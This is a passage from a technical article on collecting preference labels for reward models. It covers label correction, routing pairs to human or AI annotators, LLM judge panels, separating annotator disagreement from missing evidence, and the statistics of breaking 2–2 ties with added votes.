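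Correcting 7% of the labels can add at most 7 percentage points of accuracy, so any improvement beyond that must come from the automated steps. Those steps could do harm where people really disagree. If 60% of the labels on similar pairs are for A, a reward model will score A higher on all of them, and the 40% that are for B will look like mistakes. Flipping those labels would erase the evidence that the preference was weak.

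*Skywork-Reward-V2*, which curated 40 million preference pairs down to 26 million, uses human labels to find where its reward model is weak. When the model gets a human-verified pair wrong, the system retrieves up to eight similar pairs for language models to label, with human-labelled examples as a guide. It retrieves fewer when the model is right and its confidence is high. But a well-calibrated model should have low confidence on a pair that divides people 60–40, so the system may keep collecting such pairs after the model has learned all it can from them.

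In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) choose which people to ask as well as which pairs to ask about. They use the average prediction of three other models to estimate the squared error of the model's predicted probability. If the model gives response A a 90% chance of being preferred but the others average 30%, the expected error is 0.57. If all of them predict 50%, it is 0.25, so the method prioritises the first pair. It can also give extra weight to people whose preferences the AI labels represent poorly.

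With simulated human labels on 20% of comparisons, the resulting policies recovered 75–86% of the difference in prediction quality between training only on AI labels and training only on correct labels. The simulated humans were personas with synthetic preferences. Each gave one label per comparison, so the experiment does not show how routing would affect a panel's vote split.

AI panels can also add judges selectively. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) uses a small labelled sample to find which judges add information to those already on the panel. On LLMBar, a set of difficult response pairs, this policy was right 73.3% of the time with an average of 3.5 judges, compared with 66.9% for a flat panel of all seven. On Chatbot Arena votes, it stopped at one judge. Calling all seven and learning to weight their answers usually gave better-calibrated predictions,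 but cost two to seven times as much. *SCOPE* (2026) lets a single AI judge abstain on uncertain pairs, with a statistical guarantee on the error rate for the pairs it does judge. A developer could send the pairs it abstains on to human annotators.

### Ignorance or disagreement?

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates two reasons for uncertainty about an item. People may be divided, which more votes cannot change, or there may be too little evidence about how they are divided. Lail treats an AI judge's prediction as a number of imaginary votes, adds the real ones, and calculates how much one more vote would reveal about the true vote shares.

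The test used 3,113 pairs of sentences with 100 human labels each. When Lail ranked the items by this measure and sent the top tenth to people, their labels removed 15.0 units of error, compared with only 8.2 when he ranked them by total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, which is statistically hard to distinguish from the best result. The judge's stated confidence did not help. It averaged above 90 out of 100, although the judge's predictions were often far off.

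The same calculation shows a limit of adding annotators only after disagreement. Under the uniform prior on p, the information from one more vote, in natural-log units, is:

| Votes so far | Information about p from one more vote |
|---|---|
| 1–0 | 0.137 |
| 2–1 | 0.090 |
| 3–0 | 0.084 |
| 2–2 | 0.076 |

A fourth vote gives almost as much information about p after a 3–0 vote as after a 2–1 vote. The three-then-two rule is efficient for finding the winner, but a developer who wants to know how strong the preferences are has nearly as much reason to add votes to unanimous pairs as to split ones.

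### When a fifth annotator breaks a 2–2 tie

A 2–2 vote seems the most obvious case for adding another annotator, because a fifth vote always breaks the tie. If annotators are right 70% of the time, about 26% of pairs split 2–2. Settling those pairs with a fifth vote instead of a coin toss raises overall accuracy from 78.4% to 83.7% and adds an average of only 0.26 votes per pair.

When a fifth annotator breaks a 2–2 tie, the 3–2 result provides only one vote's worth of evidence about which response is better, because the first four votes cancel. Like any one-vote win, it is no more reliable than a single vote on a new pair, and it is less reliable when pairs differ in difficulty.

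*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026), which studies repeated answers from language models, gives a reason to keep adding annotators after a 3–2 vote. Its rules never stop after a single answer, when the lead is one vote. They also never stop at a larger count with a one-vote lead, such as 3–2, because that count contains more disagreement.

If a developer keeps adding annotators after a tie until one response leads by two votes, and annotators are right 70% of the time, each tied pair would need an average of 3.4 more votes, and accuracy on those pairs would rise to 84.5%. If annotators are right only 55% of the time, each tied pair would need about 4.0 more votes, and accuracy would reach only 60%. The developer would therefore spend the most on pairs where the choice matters least to the population as a whole.

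The fifth annotator should judge the pair without knowing about the tie. An expert brought in to break the tie may give a better answer, but the dataset should record it separately because the expert was not drawn from the original pool.

If the fifth vote does come from the same pool, per-vote training gives it a sensible weight, because training stops widening the gap at 0.41. Training on a majority label would keep widening it.
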